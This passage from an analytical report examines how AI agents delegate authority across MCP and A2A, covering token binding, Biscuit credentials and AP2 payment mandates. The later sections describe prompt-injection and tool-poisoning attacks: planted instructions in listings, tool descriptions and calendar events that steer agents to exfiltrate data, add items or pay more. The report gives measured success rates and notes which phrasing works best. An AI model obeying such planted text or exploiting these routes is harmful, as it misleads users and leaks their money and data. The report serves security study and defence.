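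A key-bound token works only for a party that holds a particular private key. One standard method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF published in 2023:

1. The hotel's agent creates a public and a private key and keeps the private one secret.
2. When it requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token.
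3. For each request, the agent signs a short proof that includes the address it is calling, the time and a unique identifier.
4. The loyalty scheme checks the proof and compares the public key with the hash in the token.

The travel company's agent can copy the token but can't sign a new proof. It could try to resend an old proof, so each proof contains a time and an identifier that the loyalty scheme can record.

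Key binding also prevents legitimate token sharing. If the hotel wants another agent to redeem the points, that agent needs its own token tied to its own key, so chains of agents also need something like Token Exchange. Key binding doesn't protect users from a token's rightful holder either. If Ana had 5,000 points in mind but the scope lets the hotel's agent spend 20,000, the agent can spend all 20,000 with a valid proof.

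Model Context Protocol's core rules use bearer tokens and don't list DPoP. AGNTCY has sketched a token for A2A that would identify the user, the chain of agents and the A2A task. It would also include the hash of a key and list the permitted actions, such as restarting one specific service. A loyalty scheme could check such a token much more closely than one that only permits spending points, but AGNTCY's identity service doesn't issue these tokens yet.

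### Asking the user in the middle of a task

An agent often discovers that it needs more authority only after it has started work. The hotel's agent might find halfway through the booking that 5,000 points would pay for breakfast. If it can contact Ana directly, it can ask her. Otherwise it can use what A2A calls in-task authorization and pass the request to its client.

To do this, the agent pauses its task by setting the task's state to auth-required. The travel company's agent can meet the request itself, ask another person or service, or reply to correct or refuse it. It might do the last of these if Ana has already said no to breakfast, for example. If it can't resolve the request, it pauses its own task too, and Ana's assistant asks her. Ghumare observes that authorization requests chain in the same way as delegation, but in the opposite direction.

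Ideally, Ana approves the request on the loyalty scheme's own page, and the scheme sends the credential straight to the hotel's agent. In early versions of A2A, such as 0.2.1, the client instead obtained the new credentials and supplied them in its next message. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, a product feature for A2A version 0.3, still looks for the second access token inside the message.

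This is reasonable when only two agents are involved, but in a longer chain every agent on the way can read the token. Version 1.0 therefore has credentials delivered outside A2A by default. If agents agree to send credentials through the chain, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends encrypting any sensitive contents so that only the agent that requested them can read them.

Even the recommended route has a weak point, because the explanation and any link still pass through the travel company's agent. A dishonest agent could replace the hotel's link with one that requests access for itself. The loyalty scheme's page would then name the travel company instead of the hotel, and Ana would have to notice the difference.

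Under the working draft, the pause itself doesn't grant permission, and approval for 5,000 points doesn't automatically cover a later message about a spa visit. If an agent needs approval for specific operations, its developer has to define how to identify the approved operation and check it before the agent acts.

According to AGNTCY, one advantage of sending requests up the chain is that the person who decides can see both the original goal and the specific action an agent several hops away is requesting. Ana knows she wanted a cheap weekend, so she can judge whether breakfast is worth 5,000 points. The loyalty scheme can't make that judgment, because her goal exists only as ordinary text and no token contains it in a form software can check.

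Developers are also trying other forms of approval. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) presents an extension that lets a user answer an auth-required request with a signed credential from a digital wallet. The A2A project now hosts the specification, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension*, as an experiment.

### A reimbursement claim with four parties

Donno and colleagues built a small A2A system to see what it takes to check both the caller and the authority. Their example is an invented health insurance claim. A reimbursement client starts the request, and a patient's agent states what the patient has authorized: the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. A hospital's agent validates the claim, and an insurer's agent decides on it.

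The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each adding a layer to the one before:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: ordinary A2A | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed statement about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization, which travels down the whole chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
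| C3 | A new signature by the sender on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The evidence in C2 contains a hash of the authorized terms, the list of participants, an expiry time and a number that the insurer accepts only once. If somebody changes the amount, the hash no longer matches.

The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. It caught an impostor posing as another agent, altered requests, a change to any of the five authorized terms, an unexpected participant, a substituted destination and expired evidence. It also caught two kinds of replay, which need separate checks. If an attacker resends an old request, the recipient recognises its one-time number. But an agent can also sign a new request and attach an approval that the insurer has already used. The signature is then genuine, and only a separate record of used approvals exposes the reuse. In Ana's case, that record would stop the hotel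 from charging her twice on one approval.

The researchers repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts. The repetitions add little evidence because the checks are deterministic, so the same attack should fail every time. As the researchers acknowledge, the figure doesn't predict how often the system would catch attacks they didn't try.

In a separate experiment, the attacker had more power, and this time the attack succeeded. The hospital's agent received an authorization for up to €120, raised the limit to €9,000, and passed it on. The insurer's agent ran all its checks and accepted the altered authorization.

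The hospital could do this because C2 protects the evidence with an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. Checking the code requires the same key, so anyone who can check the evidence can also forge it. The hospital's agent legitimately held the key. It recalculated the hash for €9,000, produced a new code and signed the request under its own name. The HMAC worked as designed, but it proves only that somebody with the key wrote the evidence. The insurer needed to know that the patient's agent had written it.

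With a public-key signature, others can check the evidence but can't forge it. All four participants already had keys for signing requests, so the patient's agent could have signed the €120 limit too. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain, having each agent sign what it passes on, or using credentials that an intermediary can only narrow. These options would need more work on keys and policies.

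The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, and 95% of runs finished within about 13. A language model often takes a second or more to answer, so users wouldn't notice the delay. However, the measurement leaves out network traffic, and the participants knew the path and had each other's keys from the start. Agents that meet for the first time would also have to find and verify keys, which could easily take longer than the checks. The prototype also loses its record of the approvals it has received when it restarts, so a real deployment would need to store that record permanently.

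### Authority that may shrink but never grow

Only one of the original 15 attacks succeeded. The researchers added `approve_reimbursement` to the permissions that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent, and the path check accepted the result. They ran this test on the path check alone. In the full system, an outsider without the shared key couldn't have made the change, but the path check had no way to detect it.

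The missing rule is attenuation. Let Sᵢ be the set of actions that the agent at position i in the chain may take. Attenuation requires, at every hop,

Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

so each agent can pass on all of its authority or part of it, but nothing more. If this holds throughout the chain, the last agent's permissions all lie within S₀, the set that the user originally allowed. A spending limit fits the same formula. "Up to €600" is the set of all charges from zero to €600, and "up to €500" is a subset of it.

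Suppose the travel company's agent raises Ana's limit before it contacts the hotel:

| Hop | Is this the expected participant? | Limit passed on | Does attenuation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her assistant | Yes | €600 | Starting point |
| Assistant to travel company's agent | Yes | €600 | Yes |
| Travel company's agent to hotel's agent | Yes | €900 | No |

The path is correct at every hop because the right agents appear in the right order, so a check that reads only the second column accepts the chain. But a valid path doesn't imply that authority has stayed the same or shrunk. Donno and colleagues write this as VerifyPath(D) = 1 ⇏ Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ, where D is the recorded path.

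The record in Token Exchange has the same limitation. Its `act` fields identify the agents but not what each was allowed to do, and the token shows only the latest scope. The standard allows a new token to have a narrower scope than the old one but doesn't require it. The loyalty scheme therefore has to trust that an authorization server compared the scopes at every exchange.

Such a comparison is simple for €600 and €900, but harder when one company calls a permission `points:spend` and another calls it `rewards.redeem`. Software also can't reliably compare two requests written in ordinary language. AGNTCY suggests an A2A extension, so far only as an illustration, in which the caller names the operation it wants. The receiving agent could use this declaration only to narrow the caller's existing permissions, since otherwise a caller could give itself new ones by declaring them.

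Attenuation along one chain also doesn't limit what several chains do together. If the travel company's agent asks two hotels for a room and gives each a limit of €600, the formula holds for both. Each hotel can then charge €540, and Ana pays €1,080, though she meant to spend at most €600 on the trip.

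## Can a signed credential hold an agent to its user's limits?

Attenuation usually depends on somebody comparing each new limit with the last, but some credentials enforce it by design. Anyone who holds one can add restrictions before passing it on, but can't remove earlier ones. Ana's assistant could use one to give the travel company's agent part of its authority without contacting an authorization server. The payment server at the end of the chain could then confirm that nobody had raised her limit.

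### Restrictions that nobody further down can remove

Arnar Birgisson and colleagues described the simplest such credential, the macaroon, in 2014. It uses HMAC, the keyed code from the reimbursement experiment. Suppose a payment company issues a macaroon under its secret key K, and two restrictions follow:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most €600")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only Hotel Mirante")

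Each code is the key used to compute the next. The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the last code, s₂. Its holder can therefore add a restriction by computing s₃, but removing "only Hotel Mirante" would require s₁, which can't feasibly be computed from s₂. The payment company knows K, so it can recompute the chain, confirm that the last code matches and check the request against every restriction.

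If Cᵢ is the set of requests that restriction i allows, the macaroon allows

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Adding another set to an intersection never makes it larger, so a holder can append "at most €900" and the €600 limit will still apply.

Anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one, as in the reimbursement experiment. This is fine when a company checks credentials it issued itself, but it makes macaroons poorly suited to a chain of four companies.

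Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures instead:

1. The issuer creates a temporary pair of keys. It signs the first block of restrictions, together with the temporary public key, using its own permanent private key.
2. It gives the holder the signed block and the temporary private key.
3. To narrow the token, the holder creates another temporary pair. It signs its new block and the new public key with the private key it received, then passes on the token with only the newest private key.
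4. The service at the end needs just the issuer's permanent public key. It follows the signatures from block to block and applies the restrictions in all of them.

An agent further down the chain never gets the earlier private keys, so it can't remove the last block and continue from the one before. But narrowing a token limits only the recipient, because the agent that added the block still has its own copy with wider permissions.

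### From €600 to a single charge

Ana approves €600 for her trip in her bank's app, and the bank issues a Biscuit token. Her assistant settles on Hotel Mirante on Monday at 10:00 and allows 24 hours for the booking. The travel company's agent then narrows the token to one charge:

| Block | Who adds it | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana's bank | Travel only; at most €600; until Sunday |
| 1 | Ana's assistant | Only Hotel Mirante; at most €450; until Tuesday at 10:00 |
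| 2 | Travel company's agent | One charge, for booking HM-204 |

The hotel's agent presents this token to the payment server, which has the bank's public key:

| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €430 for HM-204 on Monday afternoon | Accept | It meets every restriction |
| €540 for HM-204 | Reject | Over €450, though under €600 |
| €430 to a different hotel | Reject | Block 1 names Hotel Mirante |
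| €430 for HM-204 on Wednesday | Reject | Block 1 has expired |
| €430 for booking HM-377 | Reject | Block 2 names HM-204 |
| €540, with block 1 cut out | Reject | Block 2's signature doesn't match the key in block 0 |
| €540, with a new block allowing €900 | Reject | The €450 limit still applies |
| A second €430 for HM-204 | Reject, if the server recorded the first | The token itself doesn't change when someone uses it |

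The last row requires a record of used tokens as well as cryptography. If the payment company runs several servers, they have to share that record, or the hotel could charge Ana once through each server.

The €600 limit still doesn't cap the total, because Ana's assistant could make a separate token for each of two hotels. Her bank is well placed to add up the charges, since it receives every charge to her card.

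### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, March 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which builds on Biscuit. Each new block in the token names the agent passing on the work and the agent receiving it, narrows the permissions and gives a written reason. The first block also limits how many times agents may delegate, three by default. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block with the cost and a hash of the result, but this is only its own report unless someone else countersigns it. The token travels in an HTTP header for MCP and in the task's metadata for A2A.

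It takes less than a millisecond to verify one of these tokens when it has five delegations, and each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086% of the total.

The attack results are less informative. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. The other two attacks were delegating too many times and leaving the reason blank, and the token missed them because it has no rule about either. The protocol does check for a blank reason, but an agent can pass that check by writing "booking", whatever its actual purpose.

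Prakash also leaves spending totals to other software. A budget in the token is a ceiling for that token and not a running balance.

### How the other proposals compare

Georgios Syros and colleagues (2025) take a more centralised approach in *SAGA*. Users register their agents with a provider and set rules for which other agents may contact them. The provider helps two agents establish a token that expires and works for a limited number of requests. The contact rules do little to restrict what an agent may buy.

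*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) extends existing web logins with one token that identifies the agent and another that records what its user delegated. The paper also proposes using software to translate a user's ordinary-language instructions into structured permissions that people can inspect.

AGNTCY's task-based access control already works. An administrator lists by name the tools an agent may call, such as `gmail_find_email`, and can allow a call, forbid it or require a person's approval. The service checks the rules at each call, so a change can take effect immediately, without waiting for a token to expire. Despite the name, the permission applies to the agent rather than to one task, so an agent that may charge cards for Ana's booking may also charge them for everyone else's. The token that AGNTCY has sketched for A2A would apply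 to a single task.

Several drafts at the IETF cover parts of the problem. Prakash reviewed them in March 2026:

- AIMS combines existing identity standards, but its authorization section was still a placeholder.
- Ni and Liu's draft ties an agent's identity to its owner's, for exchanges between two parties.
- Agentic JWT adds details about agents to ordinary signed tokens. A holder can't narrow one without obtaining a new token.
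- The Agent Authorization Profile adds tasks, delegation chains and human oversight to OAuth tokens.
- Transaction Tokens for Agents preserve the original user's identity across services that share a trust domain, but don't narrow permissions along the way.

All five were Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless their authors renew them.

| Proposal | What it binds | Who must be trusted | How authority ends | Testing and status |
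|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Protocol | Chain of agents, permissions, stated reason | Whoever signs the first block | Expiry, usually within an hour; optional revocation list | Speed tests and six kinds of attack; research code |
| SAGA | Pairs of agents and their users' contact rules | The central provider | User deactivates the agent; tokens run out | Tests with several models and locations; research prototype |
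| Authenticated delegation | User, agent and delegated permissions | Login providers | Expiry and OAuth's revocation methods | Design framework without a measured system |
| AGNTCY's access control | An agent and named tools | Administrator and identity service | Administrator changes the rule | Working software; task-bound version in design |
| Agent Authorization Profile | Agent, task and permissions | Each company's authorization server | Expiry and OAuth's revocation methods | Draft as of March 2026 |
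| Transaction Tokens for Agents | User and agent across one domain's services | That domain's token service | Short expiry | Draft as of March 2026 |

In Prakash's comparison, only the Agent Identity Protocol has all seven desirable properties, but this is weaker evidence for the protocol because Prakash both invented it and chose the properties. The comparison is also wrong to say that OAuth Token Exchange keeps no record of the earlier chain, since its nested `act` fields can hold one. But Prakash is right that OAuth tokens don't let a holder narrow its own authority offline, which matters when four companies share no authorization server.

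### Writing what Ana wants into a mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes furthest in turning a user's wishes into something a payment company can check. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. That month FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login standards, announced work on agent payments that draws on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. It says members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. AP2 is also an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared format for online shopping. UCP activates AP2 only if both the shop and the shopping platform support it.

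AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code, not a language model, must make the checks, and the user approves purchases on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

The approval is a signed document called a mandate. Version 0.1 had three kinds, as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), by Debi and colleagues, describes: an Intent Mandate for the request, a Cart Mandate for the final purchase and a Payment Mandate for the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces them with two kinds, each in an open and a closed form:

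| Mandate | What it says | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Which shops and items Ana will accept | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | This exact purchase | The merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | How much the agent may spend, whom it may pay and how | The company that holds Ana's card details, the card network and the payment processor |
| Closed Payment Mandate | This amount, to this payee, from this card | The same companies |

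Both closed mandates contain a hash of the hotel's signed checkout, so a thief can't attach Ana's payment to a different purchase. If Ana is present, she sees the final booking and approves the closed mandates herself. The payment company then has evidence that she agreed to this charge, which the hotel's MCP token could not provide.

### Buying while Ana is asleep

Ana can also let her assistant buy without her. Suppose she wants a double room at Hotel Mirante for 12–14 June if the price falls to €450:

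1. The assistant drafts the open mandates, which include its own public key so that no other agent can use them.
2. The trusted surface displays them. Ana approves with her fingerprint, and the surface signs.
3. At three in the morning the price falls to €430. The hotel signs a checkout, and the assistant signs the closed mandates with its own key.
4. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment credential. The hotel checks the room against her list, and the payment processor checks that the credential is for this booking.

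The limits can cover shops, items, payees, cards, dates and the size of each payment. A service that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat it as failed, which is the safe choice. For repeated purchases, AP2 has a true running budget. If the agent has already spent x₁ to xₙ and now asks for x, the check is

x₁ + … + xₙ + x ≤ B

where B is the budget.

However, AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. If one developer writes 45000 for €450 and another's software reads it as whole euros, Ana's limit becomes €45,000.

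AP2 also relies on the agent not to use one approval for two purchases. The agent must not use an open mandate for a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The security rules assign this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, which is the part an attacker can mislead. Ordinary code could check each closed mandate before the agent signs it, but in AP2 this is only one suggested method. Payment companies are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates. That seems too weak for a protocol designed on the assumption that agents will misbehave.

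Ana's chain also needs one shopping agent to delegate to another, which the AP2 specification puts out of scope. Ana's assistant could use mandates to buy directly from the hotel, but version 0.2 has no rules for giving a narrower mandate to the travel company's agent. Biscuit tokens can pass through many agents but have no shared vocabulary for hotel rooms.

### How attackers get around the mandates

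*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight as high risk. In one demonstration, a malicious merchant gets the user's spending limit raised before anyone signs it. The user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The merchant claims in its terms that checkout may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no named payee. The agent copies both into the open mandates. A second agent should raise an alarm, but an earlier change to its instructions has made it too lenient. The user sees the $80 ceiling, accepts the merchant's explanation and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

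Every signature in this attack is genuine. Aviv and colleagues propose a fixed rule that prevents merchant text from ever raising a limit, and a screen that shows the exact maximum and whether any payee is allowed. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured success rates on AP2's published sample code. They hid text in product descriptions and tried three attacks with the small Gemini models that the samples use:

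- Text telling the agent to look up another customer's payment methods worked in 90% of 50 trials. The lookup happens before there is a purchase to approve, so no mandate covers it.
- Text telling the agent to change the purchase, for example by adding an item, worked in 56% of 50 trials.
- A false statement, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued and a more expensive one had replaced it, worked in 73.3% of 90 trials on a newer model.

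The sample agent for purchases with the user present set no limits, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list of limits is empty. Louck and colleagues therefore took successful attacks on 27 models and tested which ones limits would have stopped. A list of allowed payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect the money. A ceiling at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated prices but let through all 597 unwanted extras, because these didn't change the total. To catch extras, the researchers compare each line of the purchase with what the shop displayed.

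None of the checks on the signed purchase could stop the false statement. In tests, they accepted all 68 purchases in which it had steered the agent to the more expensive product, because the shop did offer that product at that price and the signed purchase matched the offer exactly.

### A booking that meets every limit

Ana has a bad back and wants a cheap, restful weekend. Hotel Mirante has a double room for €310 on the ground floor. Its listing falsely says that this room has been withdrawn and that a "superior" double replaces it. Her assistant believes this and books the superior room:

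| Signed limit | The booking | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel Mirante only | Hotel Mirante | Yes |
| One double room, 12–14 June | One double room, 12–14 June, on the fourth floor with no lift | Yes |
| At most €450 | €445, non-refundable | Yes |
| One charge within 24 hours | One charge, an hour later | Yes |

The mandates did limit the damage. If L is Ana's limit and p is the price of the room she would have chosen, a steered agent can overspend by at most L − p on one booking, here €140. AP2 similarly says that limits bound the worst case of a bad choice. But the formula counts only money, so it leaves out drawbacks such as the four flights of stairs.

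The payment server can check a limit on an action, such as "at most €450", against the request without any information about Ana. Checking whether a booking serves her purpose, "a cheap, restful weekend", means judging which rooms were available, what she would find restful and how much extra she would pay for it.

Ana could turn parts of her purpose into limits. She could require a lift, if hotels list lifts in a standard way, or refuse any room that costs over 10% more than the cheapest match, if somebody trustworthy records the alternatives. But she would have to think of each requirement beforehand, and each one can block a good booking, as when a €450 limit rejects a perfect room at €455. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare this problem to writing contracts in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018). Contracts can't cover every case either, but people can rely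 on courts and shared customs to fill the gaps, while a payment server has neither available when it processes a charge.

Signing the purpose as a sentence would give Ana useful evidence in a dispute, but it wouldn't help the server decide. Software that compares the meaning of the request with the purchase might help a little. But people use an agent when they haven't decided what to buy, and Louck and colleagues found that such software works poorly when the user asks for a type of product rather than a particular one. No product then closely resembles the request, and in their tests a setting strict enough to catch attacks also rejected many honest purchases.

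### Should the agent ask again?

Ana would have spotted the problem with the superior room in seconds. She also knows things that she never thought to tell her assistant, and she can change her mind. Under AP2, a merchant that can't confirm that a purchase meets her limits can return an error that brings her back to approve it directly.

Louck and colleagues propose asking the user whenever they haven't set a budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 steered purchases. It also interrupted all 16 honest purchases in which the user had good reason to pay more but hadn't set a budget, and none of the eight in which the user had set one.

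The researchers' conclusion that setting a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection seems too generous. Under their rule, a budget counts as approval for anything within it, so with Ana's €450 limit the superior room would have been approved without a question.

People stop reading prompts they see often, so asking every time can fail to get their attention. "Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior" (2012), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, studied the permission screens that Android phones showed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. In the paper's survey of 308 users, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

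But people don't ignore every warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in "Alice in Warningland" (2013). Users continued past about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty web certificates. A warning's design and its rate of false alarms probably both matter. Neither study involved AI agents, but there is little reason to expect people to read an agent's requests more carefully, especially if they bought the agent to save time.

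False alarms would be common for Ana too. If a dishonest seller is behind one in fifty of her assistant's more expensive choices, 49 of every 50 questions will interrupt a reasonable purchase. As the camera buyer's case shows, a user who reads the screen can also approve the wrong thing if the attacker supplied the explanation.

Asking Ana fewer, more specific questions would probably work better. She could easily say yes to "Approve €445 to Hotel Mirante?" without thinking. She has a reason to look closer if she reads, "This room costs €135 more than the cheapest one. The hotel says the cheaper room is unavailable, and we haven't confirmed this." Small, easily reversed purchases may not need a question.

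Timing is harder to fix. If the price falls at 3 a.m., the assistant can wake Ana, risk losing the room, or book without asking. If the room has free cancellation, the assistant can book it at once and let her decide when she wakes up.

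## Can an agent tell another party's data from its user's instructions?

The hotel listing that steered Ana's assistant to a more expensive room contained a false statement. A listing can also contain an order, such as to cancel the guest's other bookings. A human travel agent would find that odd and ignore it. A language model receives its developer's rules, Ana's request and the listing as one stretch of text, called its context, and has to work out which parts to obey. Planting an order in the listing is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model obeys.

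Checking identities doesn't prevent an agent from mistaking another party's data for its user's instructions. Suppose a hotel's agent reads guests' emails through an MCP server that the hotel runs. The server's certificate is valid, the token has the right audience, and the server returns, unaltered, an email in which a stranger asks for a refund to a new card. Every check passes because the checks concern the server, not the text it returns. A server whose identity has been verified can also send harmful text of its own.

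With A2A, the agent can't treat everything from outside as information, because agents send each other messages for the recipient to act on. The hotel's agent should book a double room if the travel company's agent asks for one, but it shouldn't hand over a list of the other guests. So it needs to establish whose instruction it is reading and what that party is entitled to ask for.

### How outside text reaches the model

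An MCP host typically puts all tool descriptions into the context before the user has asked for anything, so the model also reads about tools it will never call. Tool results arrive after each call. In A2A, the client's model reads Agent Cards to choose an agent, and then the models on both sides read each other's messages and results.

Some information about origin travels with each kind of text:

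| Text | Who may have written it | Marks that come with it | What the marks leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool description | The server's developer | Tool name; optional hints about what the tool does | Whether anyone has vetted the text |
| MCP tool result | The server's developer, or anyone whose text the server fetched | The server's own statement of its name; optional notes on audience, priority and date | Who wrote each passage |
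| Agent Card | The agent's owner, or a forger | Optional signature | Whether the text is safe for a model to read |
| A2A message | The sending agent, its user, or anyone whose text it read | The sender's login; a role, either user or agent | Which words came from the original user |

An MCP host can identify which server sent a result because each of its clients connects to only one server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* makes the host responsible for enforcing the boundaries between servers, but the host also combines text from all of them. Unless the host's developer labels the text at that point, the model may have only the wording to indicate the text's source.

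Even a careful developer can label data only with the information the host has. The host can identify the mail server an email came through, but it has no verified field for the email's author. The audience note on a tool result indicates who should read it, not who wrote it. Since July 2026, servers SHOULD include their name in every result, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) explains that the protocol doesn't verify this name and that software SHOULD NOT rely on it for security decisions.

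A2A's role field can be misleading. The specification uses the user role for anything a client agent sends to a remote agent. When the travel company's agent writes to the hotel's agent, the message has the user role, although Ana didn't write it and may never see it. Model providers use the same word for the person giving the model its task. A developer who copies the A2A role into the model's input gives the travel company's words, and anything the company has quoted, the same standing as the user's own instructions.

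As the Agentic AI Foundation points out, clients should also treat an Agent Card as untrusted input, because it goes into a model's context and tells the client where to send work. A signature doesn't stop the card's author from writing instructions into a skill description.

The MCP specification leaves much of this to developers. It lists principles for safe use, including that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The principles aren't formally binding either, because the specification gives words like "MUST" their formal meaning only when they are capitalized, and the consent principle uses a lower-case "must".

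The binding rules help only a little. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* requires servers to sanitize their outputs (MUST), but a malicious server won't. It only recommends (SHOULD) that clients, which have more reason to be careful, check results before passing them to the model.

### Four kinds of attack

Suppose the hotel's booking system uses a free exchange-rate server alongside the payment company's server. An attacker could get instructions to the hotel's agent in several ways:

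| Attack | How it might work at the hotel | Why ordinary checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | The exchange-rate tool's description tells the agent to send payments to a different account | The agent can obey without ever calling the exchange-rate tool |
| Description changed after approval (a "rug pull") | The description is harmless when the manager approves the server, and the operator adds the instruction a month later | The manager approved text that no longer exists |
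| One server influencing the use of another | The exchange-rate server returns a result that leads the agent to misuse the payment server's tool | The payment server receives a valid token and a well-formed request |
| Injection from agent to agent | The travel company's agent reads a planted instruction and repeats it in its message to the hotel's agent | The hotel's agent has correctly identified an honest partner |

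These often occur together. A poisoned description on one server usually causes harm through a tool on another, because the attacker wants access that the malicious server doesn't have.

A server's operator can change a tool description without releasing new software, because the client gets the text from the server each time it requests the tool list. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients didn't ask for approval again when a description changed. Under MCP's current rules, a server SHOULD notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but the notification only triggers a new fetch of the list and doesn't trigger a new request for the user's approval.

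One server can also interfere with another through tool names, which need to be unique only within a server. Two servers can therefore each offer a tool called `search`. Hosts SHOULD tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix, but a server's stated name isn't guaranteed to be unique either. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) treats the lack of a mandatory link between a tool and its provider as a weakness measurable by how often a host runs a tool from the wrong server.

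Injection between agents is the hardest kind to trace. The travel company's agent may summarise what it has read, so the planted instruction reaches the hotel in an honest agent's own words. Signing each message wouldn't help, since the honest agent would sign the instruction along with everything else. Grith's *Google's A2A Protocol Has Zero Defenses Against Prompt Injection* reports that A2A has no mechanism for detecting or preventing this. Grith is a security vendor with products to sell, but the point is fair. It is less clear how such a mechanism could work, because A2A can't determine which requests the hotel should refuse.

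### A calendar event with instructions in it

In one demonstration, researchers hid instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, which an agent then read through an MCP calendar server. The agent also had a tool for running code on the user's computer. The calendar server and the tool that ran the code both worked as intended. Model Context Protocol (2026) uses the case to show how someone who controls one piece of text can get an agent to read private data and send it out.

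The project's post describes the case in terms of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three is at risk, and a tool that runs code can provide the third by itself. According to the post, such a tool would be just as dangerous if the host's developer had built it in. MCP makes it easier to combine the three, because users routinely connect several servers in one session and nobody reviews them as a set.

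### How often the attacks work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured tool poisoning with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. Each case added a poisoned tool description to the server's genuine ones and gave the model a harmless request. An attack counted as successful if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

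Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the average at 34.3%. Models almost never recognised the danger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the planted text.

The researchers excluded invalid responses, which raises the attack success rate for models that often produce them. They also counted an attack as failed when the model called the poisoned tool itself, which lowers the rate. These cases made up 18.9% of failures, but a user whose agent had just run a malicious tool wouldn't see that as a successful defence. The benchmark recorded what the model tried to do, so a host that asked the user first could still have prevented some of the damage.

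Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their data support this well for reasoning, which increased the attack success rate at every size of Qwen3 they tested. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, the 14-billion version was more resistant than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion version was more resistant than the 32-billion one.

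Stock phrases that try to override earlier instructions raised the average attack success rate by less than three percentage points. A rule planted in a tool description worked well enough if it came with a plausible reason, such as security logging. A filter that looks for crude commands in tool descriptions would therefore miss many of these attacks. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, kept the user's intended action and changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email.

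In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested whether MCP itself makes attacks easier by running 847 scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, once with tools connected directly and once through MCP. They then repeated them with AttestMCP, their proposed extension, which adds certificates for what a server may do, authenticated messages, origin labels on some requests, and permission checks when data passes between servers.

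| Attack | Direct connection | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a document or other data the agent reads | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Influence across servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Server's request to use the host's model ("sampling") | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

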